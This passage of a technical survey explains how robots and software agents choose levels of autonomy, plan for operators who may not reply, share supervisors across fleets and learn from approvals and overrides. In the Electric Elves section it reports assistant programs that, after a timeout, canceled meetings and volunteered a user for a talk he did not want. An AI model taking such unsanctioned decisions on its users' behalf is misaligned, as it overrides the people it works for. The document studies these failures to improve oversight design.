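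Write $l$ for the level the robot used last and $l'$ for the one it chooses now. The lowest expected cost of reaching the goal is then

$$V(s,l)=\min_{a,\;l'\in\kappa(s,l,a)}\Big[\bar C(s,l,a,l')+\sum_{s'}\bar T(s')\,V(s',l')\Big]$$

This is the earlier equation, except that the robot now chooses an action and an autonomy level together, and considers only the levels that the autonomy profile permits.

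Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence for an action as the level of autonomy that minimizes this expected cost when the planner knows the human's true response probabilities. Competence therefore depends on the human as well as the robot. If a nervous supervisor grabs the controls on every second crossing, asking for approval may have a lower expected cost than supervision, even though the robot drives well. The definition avoids an arbitrary cutoff, such as calling a robot competent once it succeeds 95% of the time, but a robot's competence can fall just because a different operator takes over.

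The state includes the previous level $l$ because the human's response can depend on it. Someone who has been supervising for a while understands what the robot is doing and may be less likely to override it than someone who has just started watching. Including the previous level also lets the planner add a penalty for each change of level, which makes frequent switching less likely.

Suppose the robot must make three crossings with risks of 2%, 0.5% and 2%. If the planner chooses the level with the lowest penalty for each crossing separately, the robot is supervised on the first and third and unsupervised on the second, for a total penalty of 4.92. Supervision on all three gives 5.16. But if each change of level adds 0.5, the two changes raise the first plan's total to 5.92, so the robot should stay supervised on the second crossing too.

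One remembered level captures little of the human's history. It doesn't record that someone has already answered 30 requests this morning, which matters because people tire and become frustrated. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a model of the human's condition.

### When the rules block the goal

An autonomy profile can limit what a robot does alone because the law forbids autonomous driving in a school zone, for example, or because snow may interfere with the sensors. It can also require a car to keep control if its driver is too drowsy to take over safely. Some rules are provisional, such as requiring approval for a maneuver until the human has seen the robot do it well. The robot doesn't need information about why a rule exists, so a person can forbid unsupervised crossings on a street prone to black ice even if the robot's sensors can't detect ice.

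A badly chosen profile can make the goal unreachable. Basich and colleagues prove this with a robot that may act only with approval and a human who always refuses. The robot never leaves its starting state, so no policy reaches the goal and the shortest path problem has no solution. This can also happen in just part of the map, such as when a robot is allowed to enter a courtyard but has no permitted way to cross the road on the other side.

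One remedy is to include a level, such as manual control, that always completes the action, though using it may carry a large penalty. This guarantee holds only if a driver is available. It also conflicts with the rule about drowsy drivers, which removes manual control when the car may have no other level left. A planner can handle this conflict only if it predicts the situation and the car can stop somewhere safe.

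Strict profiles make planning faster. If the profile permits exactly one level for each action in each situation, the planner only has to solve the original routing problem, but it may miss a much better plan. With no restrictions, the best plan is always available, but the search takes longer and the robot may use a level that its owners would never accept. Basich and colleagues recommend tight restrictions where failure would be serious, such as near pedestrians or at large intersections, and looser ones on roads that testing has shown to be low-risk.

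The right set of levels also depends on how small each step is. The group modeled a car stuck behind a parked truck. The car can wait, edge out for a better view, or pass the truck in the oncoming lane. They left approval out of this model because the car makes decisions every second or so, and stopping to ask before each one could be dangerous. Approval would suit a planner that treated the whole pass as one action, as the crosswalk example does.

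### Planning around people's attention and whereabouts

Many robots plan without considering human help. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, cites the Roomba, which may lack the information that a person could carry it upstairs, and the Curiosity rover, which stops and waits for instructions when its wheels meet unexpected resistance. Such robots can request help once they are in trouble, but they can't choose a route based on where help will be available.

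Even when a plan includes people, they may need time to get ready. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (2010), Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues made the supervisor's level of attention part of the state. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and a person can drive the robot only at the highest level. The robot can request more attention, but the supervisor may refuse or be too busy. Control can pass back to the robot immediately.

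If attention must rise by three levels and the supervisor responds to half of the requests, getting a driver takes six time steps on average. The robot should therefore start asking well before the crosswalk, or take the detour if the crosswalk is only two steps away. The competence-aware model does not include this process of gaining the supervisor's attention. The 2010 model is otherwise simpler, because either the robot or the human is in control and the robot never proposes an action for approval. Mouaddib and colleagues illustrated it on a grid of 49 cells and tried it on a small Koala robot, which drove alone in open areas and asked for assistance in cluttered ones, but they reported no measurements.

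For a robot in an office building, the choice of level may depend mainly on who is available to help. In *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011) planned routes for a robot that is unsure of its location and can ask people in their offices where it is. Each person has a probability of answering, a probability of being right and a penalty for interrupting them. A planner that ignores these factors may choose a shorter path where nobody can help.

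Their test problem shows that the best route isn't always the one toward the most available helper. The robot takes one of two corridors and ends up outside Office A or Office B without knowing which. The left corridor leads to A three times out of four, and the right leads to B equally often. The correct next turn depends on the office. The robot gains 10 points for a correct turn and loses 10 for a wrong one. If it asks for help, it loses 1 point for an answer and nothing for silence. The person in A answers 70% of the time and the person in B 40%, and their answers are always right.

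If the robot never asks, it earns an average of 5 points whichever corridor it takes. If it asks, it averages about 6.4 points with the left corridor and about 8.0 with the right, even though the right corridor usually leads to the person who is harder to reach. When nobody answers, the robot guesses that it is in the more likely place, so it guesses wrong only if it is in the unlikely place and gets no answer there. After the robot takes the right corridor, the unlikely place is Office A, where someone usually answers.

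Some help involves physical work at a fixed spot. The CoBot delivery robots at Carnegie Mellon University have no arms, so somebody has to press the elevator buttons for them. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, had the robot wait at the elevator for a while and then fetch someone from an office. In slightly simplified form, the expected cost of trying an office is

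$$D+\alpha\Big[I+w\big(B+hU+(1-e)(F+R)\big)+(1-w)R\Big]+(1-\alpha)R$$

The robot travels to the office at a cost of $D$. With probability $\alpha$ somebody is in, and interrupting them has a cost of $I$. With probability $w$ that person agrees and walks to the elevator, at a cost of $B$. The person then fails to help with probability $1-e$, at a cost of $F$. If anything goes wrong, the robot starts again with the remaining offices, at an expected cost of $R$.

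The term $hU$ accounts for the chance $h$ that the helper arrives to find someone else at the elevator, which makes the trip feel pointless. Rosenthal and Veloso included it after surveying 50 people. If nobody else was at the elevator, 69% would have been willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 47% if somebody was.

$R$ is hard to compute because the calculation must be repeated for every remaining office, and ten offices can be visited in 3.6 million different orders. Rosenthal and Veloso replaced $R$ with a fixed penalty and had the robot pick the office that looked best when considered alone. This makes the problem easy to solve, but the robot's choice no longer takes into account whether other potential helpers are next door.

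With both of these office planners, the person supplies something specific that the robot lacks, either a location or the use of a finger, and the planner doesn't choose among levels of supervision. Andrés, De Barros and colleagues (2018) took a similar view of help in *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help*, which covers planning for robots that turn to a person when they can't avoid getting stuck.

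### Operators who get tired

A planner that knows how often a person makes mistakes can still choose badly if that rate changes during the day. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) treats the operator's condition as something the planner can't observe directly. In one example, a drone must take a good photo at each of four locations. An alert operator succeeds 90% of the time, a tired one 30% and the drone's own software 60%.

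The planner estimates the probability that the operator is alert and updates it after every photo. Suppose it starts at 80%. The operator's expected success rate is then 78%, so the operator should take the photo. If the photo is bad, the probability that the operator is alert drops to about 36%, because a tired operator is seven times as likely to produce a bad one. The expected success rate drops to about 52%, so the software should take the next photo. Because the planner estimates alertness from the results of the work, it doesn't need a camera pointed at the operator's face.

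In 2,000 simulated flights, this planner used less fuel than one that assumed the operator would tire after a fixed number of tasks. The difference was a few percent when both planners had the right average rate of fatigue, but much larger when the operator tired sooner than expected. No human operators took part. In a second test, on the video game Angry Birds, two programs of different skill stood in for the human.

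Costen and colleagues criticize the 2020 competence-aware model for assuming that the human driver is perfect. This criticism applies more to how the model was used than to its equations, because the human transition model $\tau_H$ can include mistakes, such as a 5% chance that the human also gets the robot stranded. But in the simulations, a human who took over always completed the maneuver, and the guarantee that the robot can reach its goal relies on a level that never fails. The equations also cannot represent an operator whose reliability changes without the robot observing it.

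Fatigue is harder to handle when several robots share one operator. If each robot has 100 possible states, five robots have ten billion joint states. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) avoid planning over joint states by having each robot plan separately and bid for the operator. Each robot bids the amount it expects to gain from human control over acting alone. The highest bidder gets the operator, and all the robots benefit from what this reveals about the operator's ability. The bids include a bonus for learning about the operator, because a robot planning only for itself would undervalue information that helps the others. But each robot still plans as if the operator will always be free, so it may enter a state where it needs help and then be outbid.

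### Hidden states and computing time

Adding levels to a fully observed problem takes fairly little extra computation. With four levels, there are four times as many states and four times as many actions. A map with 10,000 states and five actions in each has 50,000 state-action pairs to evaluate, and the competence-aware version has at most 800,000. A computer can handle that easily, though the number grows quickly if designers also add traffic, weather and other things a human might react to.

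The larger problem is that this approach assumes the robot knows its current state. A designer can sometimes work around this by including what the robot doesn't know in the state. In the parked-truck example, the position of an oncoming car can be "unknown" until edging out reveals it. This doesn't help when the robot is unaware of its error, such as when it believes it is at one corner but is at another.

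Basich and colleagues give two reasons why their model is hard to extend to hidden states. First, if the robot estimates a 70% chance that it is at Elm Street and a 30% chance that it is at Oak Street, and the operator refuses a crossing, it isn't clear which street the refusal should count against. Second, it isn't clear what competence means for a robot that is unsure where it is, since the best level might be unsupervised at one street and manual at the other.

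Planning with hidden states also takes far more computation, because the planner has to consider every degree of belief it could have about them. Rosenthal and colleagues note that solving such problems optimally is PSPACE-hard, so in practice no known method stays fast as the problems get larger. Planners therefore approximate the solution. Costen and colleagues used three million sampled trials to plan for their drone, even though the problem had only four locations and an operator who was either alert or tired.

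Recent work avoids some of this computation. Jiang and colleagues, whose four-legged robot learned when to alert its supervisor, describe the task as one with hidden states but don't calculate the probability of each. Instead, they trained a neural network in advance on logged missions. Its inputs are the robot's recent movement and progress, a map of its surroundings and the time since its last alert. The network scores two options, alerting the supervisor and continuing, and also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help.

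Their training scores gave little weight to the human's time. A step on which the robot explored new ground earned 1 point, while an alert that led to useful help earned between 6 and 11. An unanswered alert lost a point if the robot managed alone and gained one if it stayed stuck. The scores have no term corresponding to $\rho$. The network also chooses only between asking and continuing, whereas a competence-aware planner can choose a different route or one of several kinds of supervision.

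Other current systems don't calculate costs. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of different robots, a robot works autonomously whenever possible and drops to a lower level of autonomy when it needs a human. For example, it suspends its mission while it waits for a scientist to choose where to take a measurement. This rule is easy to understand and needs no probabilities, but on its own it gives a robot no reason to take a slightly longer route that would spare the operator an interruption.

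Zilberstein proposed a compromise for robots that have to start moving before they can finish a complete plan. The planner first ensures that the robot stays in a "live" state, from which it can still reach its goal with human help, and only then minimizes cost. A rover waiting for instructions with a charged battery is in a live state, but it leaves that state if it can no longer recharge. Zilberstein hypothesized that a fairly small plan can often cover everything needed to stay live, even if it doesn't yet reach the goal. At the crosswalk, the planner would work out where the robot can safely stop before looking for the lowest-cost way across.

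## What should a robot do when the human may not answer in time?

Suppose the crosswalk robot asks for approval at the curb and nobody replies. The delivery is delayed, and pedestrians have to squeeze past. If the robot always waits for an answer, it will stand there until somebody notices. If it stops waiting after a fixed time, it will cross on its own judgment, which it had already rated too poor to rely on. Both rules treat a request for help as a single step, without planning for the possibility that nobody replies.

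### How the Electric Elves went wrong

An early case comes from office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the Electric Elves, a system that ran at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an assistant program called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for talks and order lunch.

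The first version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while the user's colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether to start. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. This helped at first, but one user's Friday canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another user's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. It also canceled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. One user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

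### Planning for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and postponements. In their notation, H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the machine and D postpones the deadline. H(5)A means "give the human five minutes, then decide alone", and HDHA means "ask, postpone the deadline, ask again, then decide alone". Their software assistant, Friday, postponed the deadline by pushing a meeting back. A delivery robot could do it by telling the customer that the parcel will be late.

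The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the human is likely to reply and what waiting costs. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the expected quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, $P(t)$ the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ the total cost of having waited until then. If the machine asks and then acts alone at time $T$, the expected utility is

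$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+[Q_A(T)-W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers silence. Now suppose the machine postpones the deadline by $D$ at time $\Delta$, at a price of $c$. The cost of waiting until a later time $t$ becomes

$$W(\Delta)+\big[W(t-D)-W(\Delta-D)\big]+c$$

The machine has already paid $W(\Delta)$. From then on, costs build up as they would have done $D$ earlier, when waiting was cheaper.

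In this example with invented numbers, the crosswalk robot has to choose between crossing and taking the footbridge while a customer waits outside. The operator's choice is worth 10 points and the robot's own choice 6. The operator has a 50% chance of replying in each minute. The first minute of waiting subtracts 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on. Postponing by one minute subtracts 0.4 points.

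| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 6.0 |
| Ask, decide alone after 1 minute | 7.0 |
| Ask, decide alone after 3 minutes | 6.5 |
| Ask for 1 minute, postpone, ask for 1 more, decide alone | 7.3 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | Falls without limit |

In the last row, each minute of waiting costs twice as much as the one before, but the robot is half as likely to still be waiting. Every extra minute therefore adds 1 to the expected cost, even though the operator will almost certainly reply within ten minutes.

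A time limit makes sense here only because each extra minute of waiting is worse than the last. If every minute carried the same penalty of 1, the robot would expect to wait two more minutes no matter how long it had already waited, for a further penalty of 2. An operator's decision would still be worth 4 more than its own, so the robot should wait as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues proved a general version of this result for steady penalties and a constant chance of a reply.

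In practice, the chance of a reply usually falls as the robot waits, because silence is evidence that nobody is there. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the operator is at the desk, and otherwise they have gone home. An operator at the desk has a 50% chance of replying each minute. A reply is worth 4 to the robot, and each minute of waiting loses it 1. After three silent minutes, the chance that the operator is at the desk has dropped to one in three, and the chance of a reply in the next minute to one in six. Waiting another minute would then gain the robot 0.67 on average and still lose it 1. The robot should have stopped waiting after about two minutes, when the average gain from another minute had fallen to 1.

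Buying time is most useful when replies are neither very fast nor very slow, because a quick operator would have answered anyway and an absent one won't answer however long the robot waits. Scerri and colleagues also showed that no fixed number of postponements is best in every situation. In about 70% of randomly generated problems with 3 to 25 possible decision makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once. The machine usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there when the harm from waiting grew slowly, but to give that party a brief chance and then act when the harm grew fast.

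### Seven months in an office

The rebuilt Fridays chose their strategies with a planner that looked ahead over 2,800 possible states for each meeting. The planner could not postpone a meeting more than three times. Users could add their own bans, such as one on rescheduling meetings into the lunch hour.

People took about five minutes to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days if the question was whether to give a talk. In the group's model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8, asking and then deciding alone was worth 41.9, and waiting indefinitely was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once.

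Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings moved, and the software usually made at least half of those changes on its own. It also picked the speaker for five of seven research talks. None of the four early blunders recurred, and the remaining mistakes were typically requests made a few minutes too soon. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the users were one research group that included the developers, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users started arriving early because they feared Friday would treat them as late and delay the meeting.

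As the planner's penalty for postponing a meeting rose, Friday at first asked its user more often and then less often. When the penalty is low, the software can safely postpone the meeting without asking, and when it is very high, the software can safely rule out postponing. It needs a human's opinion mainly when the penalty is between these extremes.

For choosing speakers, where reply times and costs hardly changed from week to week, the group replaced the full planner with three lines of code that asked a person, then decided alone if no answer came. In tests on three recorded cases, the simple version closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planner.

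### A handover that can fail

Friday could treat a reply as instant because a few seconds make little difference to a meeting. In a car, the person has to look up, understand the road and take the wheel, and may not do so before the car reaches a stretch of road it can't handle. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, therefore model the handover second by second, as a process that can fail.

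*Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) models the transfer of control between a car and its driver. The car tracks how much time is left, which message it last sent and how long ago. It can't observe directly whether the driver is attentive, so it estimates this from sensors such as an eye tracker. Each second it can send a message, stay quiet or abort by pulling over. A continuous alarm works better than a blinking light but annoys people more. The process ends when control passes, when the car aborts, or when time runs out with the wrong party in charge.

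The model rules out that last ending. Aborting early carries a heavy penalty, so the car keeps trying to reach the driver. At the final step, aborting carries no penalty and sending one more message risks the worst possible outcome, so the best policy always aborts if control hasn't passed by then. Wray proved that the car therefore always ends up driven by a person who can handle the road, driven by its own software on a road the software can handle, or parked at the roadside. Once parked, it can ask the driver again.

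A separate planner chooses the route, using only the handover model's probabilities of success, failure and aborting. Planning the route and the handover together would have made the smallest test problem 387 times as large.

Wray tested the combination on street maps of ten US cities, assuming that the car could drive itself only on main roads with speed limits of at least 30 mph. The car alone could reach the destination in three cities. The car and driver together reached it in all ten, and the car drove for about half the time it could have. Their trips took 8% longer than a human's on average, though the Chicago trip took 43% longer. Both the human and the car were simulated, so the tests show only that the planning works if the assumed reply probabilities are right.

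### When stopping is dangerous

The proof also depends on Wray and colleagues' stated assumption that the car can always abort safely. After aborting, the car should be in a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that a Level 4 system has to reach by itself. The risk is minimal relative to what is possible at that moment, so it can still be large.

Stopping is dangerous wherever other road users don't expect it or can't get around it, such as in a fast traffic lane just past a blind bend, in a tunnel, on a railroad crossing, or on a narrow street that an ambulance needs. Some machines can't hold a stable state at all, such as a drone, which uses up its battery even while hovering.

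A safe stop also takes time and space, which leaves less time for a reply. For example, a car traveling at 100 km/h might ask its driver to take over when it is 30 seconds from the end of its mapped area. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes about 190 meters, so the car has to start braking within 23 seconds of the request. If the last usable shoulder is 500 meters before the boundary, it has to start within five seconds. The deadline for a reply is therefore the last moment at which the car can still reach a good place to stop. A planner can account for this by assigning each stopping place its own penalty and sending the request earlier on roads without shoulders.

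### One operator, many robots

People also fail to answer because they are helping another robot. Suppose each robot in a fleet asks for help every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes an average of two minutes. Ten robots then take up 67% of one operator's time. Even though the operator is free for the other third, requests wait about four minutes on average, twice as long as the help itself takes.

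The reason is that requests arrive in clumps. If $\rho$ is the share of the operator's time that requests fill, the average wait for an answer is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times 2\text{ minutes}$$

With 13 robots, the wait is 13 minutes, and adding a fourteenth raises it to 28 minutes for the whole fleet. With 15 robots, work arrives as fast as the operator can finish it, so the queue never settles at a stable length.

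This formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that help times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that robots keep generating requests at the same rate while they wait. If every request took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. The third assumption matters more. A robot waiting at a curb can't make another request, so new requests slow down as the queue grows. If each robot works for an average of 30 minutes between getting help and needing it again, the waits are much shorter.

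| Robots | Share of operator's time requested | Average wait if requests never slow | Average wait if stuck robots make no new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1 min | 0.6 min |
| 10 | 67% | 4 min | 1.9 min |
| 14 | 93% | 28 min | 3.9 min |
| 15 | 100% | No stable length | 4.6 min |
| 20 | 133% | No stable length | 9.9 min |

In a fleet of 20, each robot spends 28% of its time stuck or being helped, and the figure in the right-hand column looks reassuring only because of this. The first model suits robots that carry on with other work while their questions wait, and the second suits robots that stop until they get an answer.

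Sharing operators helps in both cases. Under the first set of assumptions, requests wait four minutes when two operators each serve ten robots. If the same two people serve all 20 robots from one queue, the wait drops to 1.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

Some requests need an answer within seconds, such as when a driverless car needs a supervisor as it merges onto a freeway. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, reconstructed one day's traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. They assigned a remote supervisor only when a merging driverless car might hit another vehicle within five seconds, a window based on how quickly people usually take over. In Orange County, with a quarter of all cars driverless, 7.2 supervisors were busy on average and 24 at the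 busiest moment, compared with the 3,406 needed for one supervisor per car. The study leaves out breaks and recovery time between tasks, so a real team would have to be larger.

For this kind of work, the useful measure is the share of cars that need help when every supervisor is busy. By the standard formula for this share, if eight supervisors are busy on average, a county needs 15 to cover 99% of merges and 21 to cover 99.99%. Three such counties need 45 and 63 supervisors with separate teams, but 35 and 44 with one shared team. Hickert and colleagues also found in their traffic data that pooling reduced the number of supervisors needed by more as the required reliability rose.

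*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), an earlier paper that used this formula, assumes that help often takes almost no time, which it acknowledges is unrealistic. This matters little here because the formula depends only on the average help time.

Long jobs limit how many robots a team can handle. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated trucks driven remotely for whole trips, with drivers switching to another truck during stops. With 45 remote drivers for every 100 trucks, the fleet covered more than 95% of its usual distance in the usual time, with average queue times of 10 to 15 minutes.

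### Which robot gets the operator?

First come, first served is a poor rule when some delays do more harm than others. Suppose each minute of delay carries a penalty of 5 for a robot blocking a lane and 2 for a robot holding up a customer. The first robot needs ten minutes of help and the second needs one. Helping the lane-blocking robot first gives a total penalty of 72, while helping the other first gives 57. The classic solution, which Smith published in 1956, is to divide each job's penalty per minute by the minutes of help it needs and start with the highest result. It works when the operator knows both numbers and every job needs a human.

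A robot that isn't stuck yet may benefit more from an operator's help than one that is. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, studied delivery robots that pass through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck until a person frees them. An operator can also drive a working robot through a difficult stretch. The ideal allocation of operators depends on the state of every robot at once, so it soon becomes too much to compute as robots are added.

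Their solution is to imagine a penalty for each robot's use of an operator's time. A robot's "Whittle index" is the penalty at which it would do equally well with or without the operator. Operators are assigned to the robots with the highest indices. The computer calculates each index separately, so it doesn't have to recalculate the others when a robot joins or leaves the fleet.

In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, this index rule performed within about 13% of the optimum. In larger fleets it beat every other rule tested, including looking one or two steps ahead. The obvious rule, helping whichever robot is stuck and choosing at random if there are several, did worst. With three operators and nine robots, the index rule took about two microseconds to choose, while looking two steps ahead took about a minute.

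Dahiya and colleagues assumed that the planner is given each robot's chances of success and failure and that all operators are equally good. Costen and colleagues relaxed the second assumption with a method in which robots bid for an operator of uncertain ability. Dahiya and colleagues also assumed that a stuck robot never frees itself, which is too pessimistic for a crosswalk, where the traffic may clear before anyone answers. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) drops that assumption for software agents, which can keep looking for an answer after asking and withdraw the question if they find it. A robot that did the same would shorten the queue for the others.

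All of these methods also assume that the operator turns to the chosen robot at once. *Attune* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they watched several robots and asked them afterward what had drawn their attention. Their gaze patterns varied, so some operators may notice the same alert sooner than others. Operators may also resist a ranking they can't understand. When Jiang and colleagues tested alerts from a single robot, the learned rule led to better exploration and less work, but people trusted the simple fixed thresholds slightly more. They suggest this was because the simple alerts had consistent triggers, such as the robot stopping, that people already saw as signs of trouble.

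## How can a robot learn which level it can handle?

To choose a level of autonomy, a planner needs figures for how often the operator will refuse a request or override an action. The examples so far supplied those figures, but a newly installed delivery robot doesn't have them. Its designers may know how often it crosses a road successfully, but not how the operator in this office will respond when it tries. Basich and colleagues designed competence-aware systems, in which the robot learns this from the approvals, refusals and overrides it receives as it works.

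### From one response to a new plan

The robot records every human response along with the situation, the action and the level of autonomy. A learning program fits the feedback profile to these records, and the planner recomputes the policy with the new probabilities. After a few refusals at one crosswalk, the robot may take another street or use another level of autonomy on its next delivery. The robot also records where it ends up whenever a human takes over, so it can predict the results of human control.

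A robot can estimate its chance of approval by counting past responses. Suppose it starts as if it had already received one approval and one refusal at a quiet crosswalk, which puts the estimate at 50%. After eight approvals in a row, the estimate rises to 90%. With Basich and colleagues' penalties of 2 for a request and another 3 for a refusal, the expected penalty for asking falls from 3.5 to 2.3.

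The robot has never crossed under supervision, so its estimated chance of an override is still 50%. Supervision costs 1 and an override adds 10, so the expected cost is 6. A planner that always chose the level with the lowest expected cost would ask for approval forever, even if the supervisor would override only 2% of crossings, for an average cost of 1.2. The robot has to try supervision to find this out. Six supervised crossings without an override would lower the expected cost to 2.25, just below the cost of asking for approval.

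The group's experiments used more capable learning programs that can generalize between similar situations, so a refusal at one busy crosswalk also affects predictions for others. The group limited this generalization for a simulated car that had to pass an obstacle by driving in the oncoming lane. If a human let the car edge out while an oncoming vehicle was far away, the car's predictions for vehicles at other distances did not change.

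### Permission to try a higher level

Trying a new level can be dangerous, so the robot needs a human's permission first. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration. The robot considers only the levels it is already allowed to use and their immediate neighbors. For example, a robot limited to manual control and approval can consider supervision but not unsupervised operation. It picks one of these levels at random, favoring those with a lower expected cost. If the level is new, the robot asks the human to permit it for that action in that situation, and adds it to the autonomy profile only if the human agrees.

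The robot picks a level with probability proportional to $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is the expected cost of finishing the task if it uses that level now. If the costs are 10 for manual control, 2.3 for approval and 6 for supervision, and the rest of the trip is the same in each case, the robot would pick supervision only about 2.4% of the time. The 2022 version by Basich and colleagues gets the robot to try such levels sooner by raising a level's odds each time the robot passes it over.

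The group calls a robot "level-safe" if it never uses a level that its human wouldn't allow. They prove that a robot that starts out level-safe stays that way under gated exploration. This guarantee protects people only as well as the human judges the risks. The standard is also weak, because a level counts as allowed if there is any chance that the human would permit it. A human who mistakenly says yes to one request in 100 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 requests. The published procedure adds levels to the profile but has no step for removing them.

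### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually use its competence, meaning the cheapest level given the human's true responses, for every action in every situation. The theorem has four conditions:

- The human responds with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current situation, the action and the level of autonomy.
- The robot keeps getting feedback on every action in every situation.
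- A chain of neighboring levels connects the robot's initial autonomy profile to the best level, and the human would permit every level in the chain.
- The robot uses gated exploration, then stops exploring once it expects more feedback to make almost no difference to its choices.

The argument relies on the law of large numbers. If the human's probabilities are fixed, the proportions in the robot's records approach them, whatever the robot assumed at the start. The planner can then calculate the best level, and the robot always has some chance of reaching it through exploration.

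The theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes, and its conditions are hard to meet. A robot that has learned to avoid a street, for example, gets no more feedback there. A company might also permit approved crossings and unsupervised ones but have nobody to supervise, which would remove the level that connects the two.

The best level for a robot can still be a poor one. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* that the theorem doesn't cover how good the robot's competence is. For example, if an operator refuses every request, a robot that hands over control at every crosswalk has learned its competence perfectly.

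Competence is a measure of the human and robot as a team. The robot learns to predict the human's responses without checking whether they are justified. If an operator wrongly believes that the robot can't see cyclists, the robot will learn to rely on manual control wherever there are cyclists, and a better camera won't help until the operator's opinion changes. An operator who trusts the robot too much causes the opposite problem. The method assumes that the robot's own success probabilities are accurate wherever the human lets it act, so the feedback can't correct a mistake they both make.

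### Simulated deliveries and drives

In a 2020 paper, Basich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that delivered packages around a campus. The robot had to cross roads with varying traffic and open doors in three colors. A door's color showed whether the robot was allowed to open it, but the colors' meanings differed between buildings, so the robot had to learn them from human feedback. At first it could use only manual control or approval at roads and doors, but it could act unsupervised elsewhere.

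In one experiment, the robot repeated the same delivery. The table shows the share of its actions at each level.

| Level | First delivery | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Approval-gated | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

The robot relied heavily on supervision around delivery 25, then stopped using it. Its expected costs rose at first, then fell. By delivery 150 it no longer asked for approval, and it acted at the best level in nearly all the situations its route could still lead to. Across the whole campus the share was lower, about 90%, because the robot had stopped visiting most places.

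In the other experiment, the start and destination changed every time. The robot was at the best level in about 95% of all situations by delivery 150 and nearly 100% by delivery 450. It needed about 375 feedback signals, compared with about 275 for the repeated delivery. The extra 100 signals are probably worth collecting if the robot will get new addresses, because it will already have learned about streets that a fixed route would never include.

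The simulated car that had to pass an obstacle learned faster. It reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 feedback signals, most of them in its first 20 attempts. It then completed the whole maneuver unsupervised, so it received no more feedback. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) reports that the expected cost fell from about 25 to about 10 over roughly 30 attempts.

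For the journal version, Basich and colleagues simulated a learning car navigating Amherst, Massachusetts. On a fixed route, the car needed fewer than 40 feedback signals to become clearly cheaper to run than a car that always drove under supervision and didn't plan for human responses. On random routes, humans kept overriding the always-supervised car at a steady rate, while the learning car's need for feedback leveled off. The learning car also came to avoid the town center and the university, where pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads made interventions likely.

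The group varied how consistent the simulated human was. A human with a consistency of 0.8 followed a fixed rule 80% of the time and otherwise responded at random. The car needed about twice as many signals with this human as with more consistent ones. But even this human answered 90% of requests correctly, because a random choice between yes and no is right half the time. Another simulated human started at 0.6 and improved by 0.1 per route, to represent someone getting to know the car. The car learned quickly with this human too, but the test was easy because the human was perfectly consistent from the fifth route onward.

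These experiments simulated every human, including the manager who granted permission. In the journal version, the simulated manager permitted unsupervised operation once the chance of an override appeared to be below 15% for navigation or 5% for passing an obstacle. A real manager might look at crash records or ask an engineer, but the simulated one relied only on overrides, which would be risky with an inattentive supervisor. If 20% of maneuvers need an override and the supervisor notices only half of them, the car records an override rate of 10%, which is low enough for unsupervised navigation.

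An estimated override rate can also fall below a threshold by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate in one situation is below 5%, a robot needs 59 supervised attempts in a row without an override. With the 5% threshold, the car needed slightly more than 100 overrides to reach the best level in every situation it could get into. That count excludes actions the supervisor let pass, so it measures the burden on the human but not how much the car had to drive.

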